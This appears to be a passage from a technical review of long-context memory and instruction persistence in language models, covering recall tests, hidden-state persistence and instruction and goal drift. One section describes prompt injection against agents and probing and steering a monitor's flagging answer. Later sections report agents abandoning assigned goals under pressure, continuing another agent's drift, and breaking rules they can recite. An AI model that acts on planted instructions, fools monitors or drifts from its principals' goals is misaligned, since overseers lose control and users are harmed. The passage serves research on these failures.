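Lindqvist and Orvieto next examined how much of this capacity language models use. They trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. The recurrent models predicted most tokens about as well as a transformer did. The gap was largest when a rare token had appeared at least 512 tokens earlier and the same token preceded it both times. In those cases, the recurrent models typically assigned the correct token 43% to 59% of the probability that the transformer did. When the preceding tokens differed, the figure was at least 82%.

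In a copying test, the models read a passage twice and had to predict each token of the second copy. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the transformer got 95.4% right and DeltaNet 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50%, no better than its score without the first copy. After training on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. Its state was no larger than before, so its earlier failure came from training.

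After training on copying, the transformer scored perfectly up to 4,096 tokens but got only 3% right at 8,192. DeltaNet's accuracy fell more gradually, to 62% at 16,384 tokens. The transformer's cache still contained the passage's exact keys and values, but the model had never learned to read them at such distances.

Ordinary text gives a model little practice at recall. Only 1.7% of the tokens completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier in the same text. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. Making both changes for the last fifth of training raised the recurrent models' average accuracy at extracting details from documents by 18.5 percentage points, but slightly worsened their predictions of ordinary text. When both changes were used throughout training, Kimi Delta Attention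 reached 48.9% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for a transformer with standard training.

A model can also recall most of an answer and still get it wrong. In needle tests, this version of Kimi Delta Attention produced the complete answer 54.4% of the time, but it predicted 98.1% of the answer's tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens at each step.

### Finding information without matching words

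Recall depends on the exact wording of the prompt, even when attention has a perfect copy of the document. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer in a document with a random word or phrase, then asked the original question. The transformer gave the replacement in 16.4% of cases, and in 73.8% when the prompt instead ended with the four words that came just before the answer in the document. The figures for Kimi Delta Attention were 14.4% and 60.3%. Part of the difference is explained by the replacements being implausible answers to the question.

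In the NoLiMa test, as *HeadMem* (2026) describes it, the question and the sentence planted in the text share almost no words, so the model has to connect them through background knowledge. For example, the text might mention that someone lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. The planted sentence appears at five depths in the text.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two small open-weight transformers on NoLiMa and a more ordinary question-answering test.

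| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Both models lost only about a tenth of their accuracy on ordinary questions between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. On NoLiMa, one lost about half its accuracy and the other lost nearly all of it. Larger current models may do much better.

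Part of the problem is how transformers represent position. Many models use information from the middle of a long text less well than information from either end, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". Adjusting the position signal according to the question raised the NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The planted sentence was the same, so the unadjusted model had failed to find information that was in the text.

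A token's position also affects how well recurrent models recall it. In single-layer copying tests, designs that correct stored values copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while plain linear attention did slightly better on the first 16.

Larger transformers can use attention to find a passage by its description at greater distances, up to a point. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares looking up a passage by its exact name with looking it up by a description, when the text also contains three decoys in the same format. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, all three transformers tested found the right passage from its description at least 90% of the time. Accuracy then fell with distance in the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but stayed above 75% up to 20,000 tokens in the model with 70 billion. At the longest distances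 (128,000 tokens for the largest model), lookup by description failed in all three models, though lookup by exact name still worked.

Recall depends on the other content in the context as well as on distance. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that passages a search system picked as relevant to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did. An agent's history is likely to contain many such passages, because most of it concerns the same task.

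All these tests include a question that calls for the information, but a standing rule usually has to take effect when nothing in the latest text mentions it. An agent about to delete an old spreadsheet may have been told hours earlier to keep anything the auditors could need, but the file listing will not contain the word "auditors". A model with a good needle score could probably quote the rule if asked. To apply the rule unasked, it must also recognise that the rule is relevant. This makes NoLiMa a closer comparison than an ordinary needle test, though it also includes a question.

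### Which layers of a hybrid retrieve

Hybrids use far fewer attention layers than ordinary transformers. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 8-billion-parameter models in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs. It also mentions a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that has one attention layer for every seven linear ones.

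Gated DeltaNet and attention layers have different strengths. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) analyses a task in which the item to retrieve depends on whether a count is odd or even. A hybrid of the two can solve it with a fixed number of written intermediate steps, while attention alone needs a number that grows with the length of the input. Gated DeltaNet alone fails, however many steps it writes, unless its state grows in proportion to the input length. These proofs assume limited numerical precision and concern what a network could compute rather than what training produces.

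In trained hybrids, most long-range retrieval seems to depend on the attention layers. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes halving the recurrent state in two models. Long-context retrieval got worse in a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, but not in Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid whose attention layers the researchers left unchanged. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

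*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers carry a representation of the target in their state and build the query that an attention layer uses to find it. An exact copy of an instruction in the cache may therefore not help if the recurrent layers fail to form the right query. The same division of work appeared in hybrids based on Gated DeltaNet and on Mamba-2, and in larger models the recurrent part was spread over several blocks of layers.

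Recurrent layers can also retrieve facts themselves. *The Key Handoff* (2026) examines four hybrids in which two to eight recurrent layers follow the last attention layer. The researchers replaced the memory of these late layers with one that contained a different fact, and left their queries unchanged. This made the answer from the new memory more likely in all four models. But the last attention layer had usually already given the original answer such a large lead that the swap did not necessarily change the model's answer.

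*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a hybrid on written-out reasoning can break its long-range recall, even with no change to its architecture. The repair involves restoring weights in the attention layers that matter most for retrieval. To identify these layers in ordinary transformers, the researchers disabled the queries and keys of one layer at a time, measured how much recall fell, and selected the quarter of layers where it fell most.

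## Measurements of persistence inside large language models

A recall test shows whether a model can produce a piece of information when a question requires it, but not whether the model's hidden states carried any trace of it in the meantime. Researchers can look for such a trace by recording hidden states while a model reads, much as neuroscientists record brain activity. In a model, they can record every unit and rerun the same text exactly or with a single word changed.

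### Changing one word

Lerner and colleagues estimated integration windows in people, or how far back an input still matters, by scrambling a story. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, introduced a finer method for language models. They gave a model two texts that differed in one word and recorded how much each unit's activity differed from then on. If the swapped word is at position k, the window of a unit is

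θ(Δ) = average of |r(k + Δ) − r*(k + Δ)|

where r is the unit's activity in the original text, r* is its activity in the altered text, and the average runs over many texts and swaps.

Most of the tests used the smallest version of GPT-2, with 12 layers, and passages of 600 words. The replacements were words that another model rated as likely in the same place. In every layer, the effect of a swap fell with distance, and a mixture of a power law and an exponential described the fall best:

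θ(Δ)/θ(0) ≈ c (Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c) e^(−bΔ)

The weight of the power law, c, rose from a median of 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11. Both parts also decayed more slowly in later layers. The power-law exponent, a, fell from 1.02 in layer 3 to 0.51 in layer 12, and the exponential rate, b, fell from 4.4 in layer 2 to 0.7 in layer 6. Even at b = 0.7, the exponential part has a time constant of only 1.4 words, so nearly all the long-range influence comes from the power law. With values close to those in early layers (c = 0.1, a = 1), a swap 100 words back has 0.1% of the effect of a swap at the current word. With values close to those in the last layers (c = 0.25, a = 0.5), it has 2.5%, and a swap 600 words back still has about 1%.

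In LLaMA, a larger model, the windows were also longer in deeper layers, mainly because the power law had more weight there. In the later layers of both models, the effect of a swap dropped once a new sentence began, even though the researchers had removed all punctuation and capital letters. Chien and colleagues had seen a similar loss at full stops in an LSTM. Paragraph breaks caused no larger drop than sentence breaks, but ChatGPT wrote the test paragraphs, and a new paragraph did not always change the subject.

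In an untrained GPT-2, the windows were flat, meaning that a swap had the same effect at every later distance. The attention formula allows this when the attention scores carry no information. The decay in the trained model therefore comes from training on ordinary text, where nearby words usually matter most.

These windows are averages over ordinary words, most of which matter little to the text 500 words later. A word such as "never" in a standing rule could have a much longer window while barely changing the averages.

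### How activity stays similar with depth

Researchers can measure the autocorrelation of hidden states, which is how similar they remain as the distance between tokens grows, without changing the text. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured it at every layer of five open-weight models with between 160 million and 9 billion parameters. In the first layers, it decayed within a few tokens. In deeper layers it was higher at any given distance, and in the deepest it levelled off and stayed flat across the whole text.

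When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens' hidden states within each text, the decay disappeared but the flat part remained. The flat part comes from the text's average hidden state, which depends on how often each kind of content occurs, not when, so it does not show that the models retained anything in particular. After the researchers subtracted each text's average, the total autocorrelation grew over the first half of the layers and then stopped growing.

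A single autocorrelation curve per layer also doesn't show how hidden states change over the course of a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, found that autocorrelation depends on where in the text one measures it, and that hidden states vary along more dimensions as the text goes on. They also approximated each hidden state as a weighted sum of the hidden states before it. With 500 tokens of context, this accounted for up to 80% of the variance, so much of what a hidden state contains is predictable from earlier ones.

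### A language with known structure

Cagnetta and Acevedo attribute the longer persistence in deeper layers to the fact that these layers represent more abstract properties of a text, which apply to longer stretches of it. A word's spelling matters for one token, its grammatical role for a phrase, and the topic for pages. Nobody has a full list of these properties for natural text, so the researchers tested the idea on an artificial language in which they knew all of them.

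Each sentence of this language starts as a single hidden symbol. Fixed rules replace that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and after five rounds there are 32 visible tokens. A hidden symbol one step above the tokens produces two of them, and symbols higher up produce four, eight or sixteen. The researchers trained a five-layer transformer to predict the tokens until its error was almost as low as the rules permit. They then fitted each of the transformer's hidden states as a sum of contributions from all the symbols, hidden and visible.

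The first layer represented single tokens and pairs, and the second added groups of four. In the third layer, the symbol for the first four tokens accounted for 99% of the variance at the fourth token, then 70%, 36% and 16% at the next three. At the eighth token it accounted for almost none, and the symbol for the first eight tokens accounted for 83%. The model kept a summary of a group for as long as it was useful, then replaced it with a summary of a larger group.

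The autocorrelation fell at the same boundaries. In the fourth layer, it dropped sevenfold between lags of three and four tokens and thirteenfold between seven and eight, where groups of four and eight end. Symbols that the model kept representing from one token to the next accounted for roughly 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation at lags of up to seven tokens. During training, autocorrelation developed at the longer lags one step at a time, as the model learned to recognise larger groups.

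From the third layer on, the layers matched the levels only loosely, and in the last layer most of the lasting summaries had given way to information for predicting the next token. These results come from one artificial grammar and one training run, but they are still the clearest demonstration that a transformer's activity can persist because of what it represents, and that it stops persisting when that content is no longer useful.

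### Splitting activity into features

To test the same idea on natural text, Cagnetta and Acevedo needed a substitute for the hidden symbols. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and describe each hidden state x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σ_j f_j d_j

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, f_j is its strength, and b is a constant. At any one token, f_j is zero for most features. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a programming keyword or a branch of science.

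A feature's persistence is defined here as the number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, average persistence rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in later ones. When the tokens were shuffled within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so most of the growth reflects the order of the text. In all five models studied, persistence grew mostly in the first half of the layers and levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter. Layers whose features were more persistent also had more autocorrelation overall, and the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 depending on the model and the text.

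Runs of fewer than two tokens are much shorter than the autocorrelations, which extend over dozens of tokens. This is partly because features flicker. In a typical layer, 5% to 11% of a feature's runs ended with the feature switching off for exactly one token and then returning. Ignoring these one-token gaps lengthened the average run by 10% to 44%. A few features in each layer also stayed active for tens of tokens.

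The researchers then tested whether lasting features produce the autocorrelation. In long runs of the most persistent features, they deleted the feature from every hidden state except the last and measured how much this reduced those states' similarity to the last one.

| Model | One lasting feature deleted | Three lasting features deleted | All active features deleted | One brief feature deleted |
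|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9% | 7.5% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.4% | 5.6% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 20.3% | 65.8% | 0.2% |
| Pythia 160M | 12.2% | 18.0% | 43.7% | 0.7% |

(Each figure is the reduction in autocorrelation on a large mixed collection of English text called the Pile. A brief feature was active at the start of the run but did not last.)

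Lasting features also tend to be stronger. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting a lasting feature removed a median of 1.2% of a hidden state's squared length, compared with 0.29% for a brief one. This fourfold difference is too small to explain the whole gap between the columns. Because the deletions were made on recorded hidden states, not in a running model, they show where the autocorrelation comes from but not whether the model's output depends on it.

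### A few slow directions

In a preliminary experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, a researcher looked for persistence in Gemma 2 2B without using features. The researcher examined one of the middle layers while the model read 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. After subtracting each document's average, the researcher measured a direction's timescale as the number of tokens until the autocorrelation along it fell below a set level. Random directions had timescales of about one token, and so did the directions along which the hidden states vary most. A search for the slowest-changing directions found a group whose slowest tenth had timescales of at least 17 tokens.

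About 31 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions accounted for 80% of the timescale above the random level. The slowest of these had a timescale of 492 tokens, while random mixtures of all 31 had a median of 25. Shuffling the tokens within each document cut the 17-token timescale to 1 token, so the persistence depends on the order of the text and not only on its vocabulary.

This result comes from one model, one layer and one collection of web pages. The slow directions mostly tracked a document's style, such as its formatting, formality or site template. They held steady throughout a page, as a representation of a standing rule might, but none of the tests included instructions.

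### Features with their own memory

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes each token separately. Lubana and colleagues point out that this assumes the concepts at one token are independent of those at the token before. Their method uses attention to split each hidden state into a slowly changing part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a rapidly changing part that is new. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) presents a simpler method that gives every feature a memory with its own decay rate, learned during training. This is a different team from the Luo and colleagues who studied forgetting during fine-tuning.

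After an ordinary feature became active, later hidden states remained shifted in its direction, and the shift faded roughly as a power law. Each doubling of the distance left about 80% of the shift in natural documents, but only a little over half in texts made of sentences from unrelated documents. These shifts carried little information, though. Using the previous token's features to improve the description of the current token removed less than 1% of the remaining error.

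In the new design, feature j has a strength a_j at each token, as before, and also a running state h_j:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

The autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state from the running states, so training raises λ_j if carrying the feature forward helps describe later tokens and lowers it otherwise. The design caps λ_j at 0.999, which limits the time constant to about 1,000 tokens.

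Suppose λ_j is 0.9 and the feature is active with strength 1 at a single token. The feature's state rises to 0.1 at that token, then falls to 0.09 and 0.081 at the next two. If the feature stays active at every token, its state climbs towards 1. A slow feature therefore responds weakly to a single mention and strongly to a subject that keeps coming up.

Luo and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia 160M, an open research model. The autoencoders represented the hidden states about as well as ordinary ones did. Most features were fast. Typical fast features responded to a fixed string, such as the word "function" in JavaScript code, while slow ones responded to topics such as cosmology, cancer research or stories of discrimination. The five slow features they list for Gemma, all among the slowest 1% of features, have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, or time constants of roughly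 4 to 12 tokens.

To test what the slow features represent, the researchers joined exam questions from different subjects into one text and trained a probe to identify the current subject. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.79 using the slowest 0.5% of Gemma's features, 0.83 using all 16,384, and 0.54 using a random set the same size as the slow one. The information came from the slow features' accumulated running states, which were clearly more alike within a subject than across subjects in the same text, while the features' strengths at single tokens hardly differed.

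### Whether a planted instruction stays detectable

The measurement closest to the problem of standing rules concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. The agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later, so a monitor needs a signal that lasts. Luo and colleagues used recorded runs, some with a planted instruction and some without, of an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B working on banking, travel and office tasks. They kept only runs in which the agent had not carried out the planted instruction, so that a monitor could not succeed merely by detecting a suspicious bank transfer.

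The researchers then ran the transcripts through Gemma 2 2B as an outside monitor. They trained a probe to detect the planted instruction from the hidden states at the instruction's last token, and applied it without retraining up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders gave the best detection immediately after the instruction, but their accuracy fell towards chance. The slow features were less accurate at first but kept a clearer signal later.

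If the slow features have time constants like those of the listed examples, passive decay cannot explain a signal at 350 tokens. Even at the highest λ listed, 0.918, less than a trillionth of the original state would remain. Features much closer to the cap could carry a signal that far, since a λ of 0.999 per token leaves about 70%. Otherwise, something must have activated the features again. Luo and colleagues suspect both slow decay and reactivation, because Gemma's attention can still reach the planted text and bring its content back into later hidden states.

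Using a fixed probe complicates the comparison. If the model represents the same fact in a different direction 300 tokens later, a probe trained at the start will miss it. The falling curves for the fast features may therefore show that the representation changed, not that the information was lost. Training a new probe at each distance could separate these cases.

The researchers also tested whether the slow features can influence the monitor's output. They appended a question asking whether to flag the transcript, then pushed the hidden state at the end of the question in the direction the probe associated with planted instructions, or in the opposite one. The push was a tenth of the hidden state's length. The direction built from slow features had the largest effect and shifted the answer towards "yes" or "no" as expected at every distance. Directions from ordinary autoencoders had small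 or opposite effects.

This is causal evidence about the monitor's answer to a direct question. It does not cover the agent, a different and much larger model whose hidden states nobody recorded. The agent failed to carry out the planted instruction in every run that had one, so a lasting sign that an instruction was present can coexist with behaviour that does not follow it.

### Persistence and model size

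Luo and colleagues also trained their autoencoders on seven Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Features tended to be more persistent in larger models. The rank correlation between parameter count and median λ was 0.927 across all ten models and 0.893 within the Pythia family. If size and persistence were unrelated, a correlation this high among seven models would arise about 6 times in 1,000.

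The Pythia result is the better evidence, because models from different families differ in training data and design as well as size. But a rank correlation shows only that the order is consistent, and the differences are small when λ is converted to time constants.

| Model | Median λ | Median time constant | 95th percentile of λ | Time constant at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.125 | 0.5 tokens | 0.445 | 1.2 tokens |
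| Pythia 12B | 0.338 | 0.9 tokens | 0.622 | 2.1 tokens |

A model with 75 times as many parameters had a median time constant about twice as long, and both medians are below one token. Based on these two end points, the median increases by a factor of about 1.4 for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, no practical increase in size would bring the median to 100 tokens, let alone the 100,000 tokens that an agent may read in one task.

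The set-up limits what can be learned from the slowest features. The autoencoders trained on stretches of 256 tokens and started each one with an empty state, so training did not reward retaining information for longer. The cap would have ruled out time constants above 1,000 tokens in any case. However, these limits do not explain the low medians. When the researchers varied the training length for Pythia 160M from 32 to 512 tokens, the median λ rose only from 0.122 to 0.151. Different starting values for λ also led to almost the same distribution.

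A more serious problem is that the autoencoders were the same size for every model. Each had 16,384 features and could activate about 20 of them per token, whether the hidden state had 768 dimensions, as in Pythia 160M, or several thousand. Larger hidden states are harder to describe with so few features. The autoencoders captured 93% of the variance in Pythia 160M but only 73% in Gemma 2 2B. Carrying old features forward gets around this limit, because the running state contains several hundred active features instead of 20. When the researchers used only the 20 strongest entries of the running state, the share of variance captured fell by 1.2 percentage points for Pythia 160M and 3.6 for Gemma. Higher values of λ in larger models could partly reflect the limit on active features. Repeating the comparison with autoencoders whose feature counts and activation limits grow with the model would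 test this.

The choice of layer also matters, since persistence grows over the first half of a model's depth. Luo and colleagues chose a layer for each model, such as layer 8 of 12 in Pythia 160M and layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. They present the comparison as an initial analysis. Their suggested explanation is that larger models can follow longer dependencies and so devote more features to them, but they have not tested whether models with higher λ use more of their context.

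### A lasting topic and a lasting rule

Even a large, well-controlled effect of model size on these timescales would not show that larger models follow instructions for longer, because most of the slow activity in these studies concerns topic or style, which the text keeps renewing. Every paragraph of an article on cosmology, for example, reactivates the cosmology features. By contrast, a rule against deleting files may appear once, in 20 tokens at the start of a task, and not be repeated in the next thousand file listings.

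Under the update equation of the persistent autoencoders, a feature that decays at a constant rate cannot both register a short rule strongly and hold it for long. Suppose a feature is fully active throughout a 20-token rule and never again. With λ at the cap of 0.999, its state reaches only 2% of its full value. With λ at 0.918, it reaches 82% but falls below 0.02% within another 100 tokens. The gates that Tallec and Ollivier derived can combine strong registration with long retention because their values change with the input, whereas each λ is fixed after training.

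Autoencoders also learn to describe whatever makes up most of a hidden state. A rule could occupy a tiny share of the state and still determine which action the model takes, and an autoencoder that missed it would score almost as well in training. Even if the state holds no trace of the rule, the model may still follow it, because attention can retrieve the rule from the cache.

Kruthof's tests showed that a model's ability to retrieve information does not guarantee that it will follow instructions. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes the ability to retrieve and use information over long contexts as necessary but not sufficient for following a constraint.

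The word-swap method could link the two kinds of measurement. A researcher could change "never" to "always" in a rule at the start of an agent's task, then track how far into the task the change affects the hidden states and whether it still affects what the agent does when it reaches the files. Skrill and Norman-Haignere swapped ordinary words in ordinary prose, and neither the autocorrelation studies nor the persistent autoencoders compared a rule's effect on a model's hidden states with whether that model followed the rule.

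## Tests of instructions that stay in the context

In the experiments in this section, the full text of the instruction stays in the context throughout. The model can read the exact words at every step, so if it breaks the instruction, it has failed to use text that is still available.

Researchers have offered four explanations for such failures. First, a growing context may dilute the attention that the instruction receives, in which case adding text of any kind should make failures more likely. Second, the model may imitate its own earlier outputs, so the effect would depend on what those outputs were. Third, the model may revert to behavior it learned in training, and every failure would then be closer to what it does without an instruction. Fourth, the instruction may have been ambiguous, in which case clearer wording should help however long the context is.

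### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each copy had its own system prompt (an instruction at the start of its context), such as "Always reply in French." For each of eight rounds, the researchers went back to that point in the conversation, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the answer with a short program. They tested Llama 2 70B on 200 conversations. As the conversations went on, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's.

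Li and colleagues suspected that compliance fell because attention to the system prompt faded. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. If attention had been spread evenly across all tokens, that share would have shrunk steadily with each new token. They acknowledge that this shows only that attention and compliance fell together.

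They then increased the model's attention to the system prompt. If the prompt's share of attention is π, their method raises it to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its instructions more consistently, but its score on a general knowledge exam fell. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and worked better in later rounds. These results do not prove that fading attention caused the drift, because extra attention could strengthen an instruction whatever the cause.

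### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether compliance falls faster for rules that forbid something than for rules that require something. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 trials. In each trial, an agent investigated a fault in a simulated web service, and at its second turn it read a policy file with eight rules. Three required a phrase in every response: an opening word, an incident number and a closing tag. The other five banned bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against each rule.

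The share of Mistral Large 3's reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Every report included the incident number and the opening word.

| Model | Parameters | No bullet points (turns 5, 16, 25) | Incident number (turns 5, 16, 25) | Closing tag (turns 5, 16, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 73%, 33%, 20% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 93%, 100% |
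| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 60%, 27%, 10% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 47%, 40%, 33% |
| Nemotron | 120 billion | 77%, 60%, 63% | 37%, 97%, 100% | 43%, 80%, 87% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

(Each figure comes from 30 trials. These four are the only models with results for each rule.)

The contrast between prohibitions and requirements is less general than the title suggests. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53% at turn 25, but compliance with the other three bans stayed at 87% or above in all four models. Qwen left out the required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every depth. The bullet rule was also partly a requirement, since the policy file told agents to use numbered lists only. All eight rules concern formatting, and Gamage did not test whether compliance with other kinds of bans, such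 as one on revealing passwords, would fall in the same way.

Gemma 4 kept following its instructions where models with 4 to 22 times as many parameters failed. Qwen and Nemotron use only 17 and 12 billion of their parameters for any one token, so their total size exaggerates the difference, but the result still shows that a large model does not guarantee compliance. Gamage did not establish why Gemma did so well.

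The cause of the decline is also in dispute. Gamage favours diluted attention as the explanation, partly because failures were predicted by the number of tokens in the context, not the number of turns. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools also reduced compliance with the bullet ban at turn 5, from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. But by turn 25, the extra text made no difference in Mistral.

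Gamage used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to compare these descriptions with slightly longer ones unrelated to cloud computing or security. The unrelated descriptions accounted for 38% of the increase in rule-breaking in Gemini and none of it in Llama. The content of the added text therefore mattered more than its length.

The model could also produce this pattern by imitating its earlier responses. Every response that contains the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a response without bullet points provides no such visible example. If the model writes one bulleted list, that list becomes an example of breaking the rule. Gamage's experiment cannot separate this effect from diluted attention.

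### Rules that models can still recite

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* reports tests of how well seven models from 2026 recall and follow a rule. At five points between turns 3 and 12, the researchers split a conversation into two copies. They asked the model to answer the user's next request in one copy and to restate the rule in the other. Models could still restate the rule in 88.6% of the cases where they broke it.

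The models showed little sign of decline over these turns. On average, they satisfied both the request and the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Most scored above 90%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 62.4% and lost 10 percentage points between the first and last tests. Bigger versions of a model did not do better than smaller ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 100% against 96% for V4 Pro, though that gap is only five answers out of the 125 tests each model took.

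Twelve turns may be too few to see a decline. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated conversations of 50 turns, using style and format rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Average compliance with a single rule fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user added the second and third rules later. Part of the 63% fall comes from the scoring, because a response had to satisfy one rule at the first turn but all three at the last. If a conversation exceeded a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest text, so some models may no longer have had the rule in their context.

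When the user replaced a rule with a new one, compliance returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. This shows that a long context does not by itself prevent a model from following a rule, and neither do 40 earlier replies written under other rules. In the attention-share calculation, context length dilutes a new rule as much as an old one, so the recovery suggests that models give extra weight to recent instructions. Compliance then fell again, often faster than it had at the start of the conversation.

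Models can also keep following a rule after the user withdraws it. *StateWise* (2026) describes 240 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B in which users gave rules and later withdrew some. Compliance with the rules still in force fell from 88.7% at the first turn to 65.3% at the eighth, yet the model kept following withdrawn rules on 11% of later turns. Asking the model to write out the current rules before each reply made both problems worse. Its lists matched the current rules only 0.3% of the time.

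### Goal drift in simulated trading

Agents can also drift from their goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a fictional investment firm's portfolio with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The agents received emails and news articles favouring the opposite goal, profit, but none contained an instruction to change course. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

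In a harder version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, then return to cutting emissions once the firm reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents more often failed by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying new ones. When the researchers also applied pressure and asked for the goal at the end, GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal, unlike the models that broke rules they could still recite.

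Arike and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of distance and imitation. To test distance, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case and barely grew with length. To test imitation, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. An agent that copied these would stop trading and get the maximum drift score. Drift grew with the number of random replies, and the agents that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most.

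Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence for imitation only suggestive. The repeated token is also a weak test of dilution, because even thousands of copies may score too low to take much attention from an instruction.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 steps under pressure, they showed no drift beyond minor fluctuations, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted again. (All these models are now well behind the best available.)

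The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

Models that had kept their goal for 30 steps of their own lost it after 30 steps taken by GPT-4o mini, so the contents of the history, rather than its length, must have made the difference. However, besides giving the models examples to copy, GPT-4o mini's steps had left the firm with the wrong stocks, and the history included messages from the simulation praising the change of direction.

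The effect also depended on the task. In a second simulation, agents had to order an emergency-room queue by insurance status, under pressure to put the sickest patients first. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task made recovery easier. An agent can also correct a queue in one step, but to correct a portfolio it must deliberately sell the wrong stocks.

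If models tend to continue what they have been doing, starting well can help them keep a goal but also make the goal hard to change. In the goal reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal, without a message announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet's reasoning version was much better at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately.

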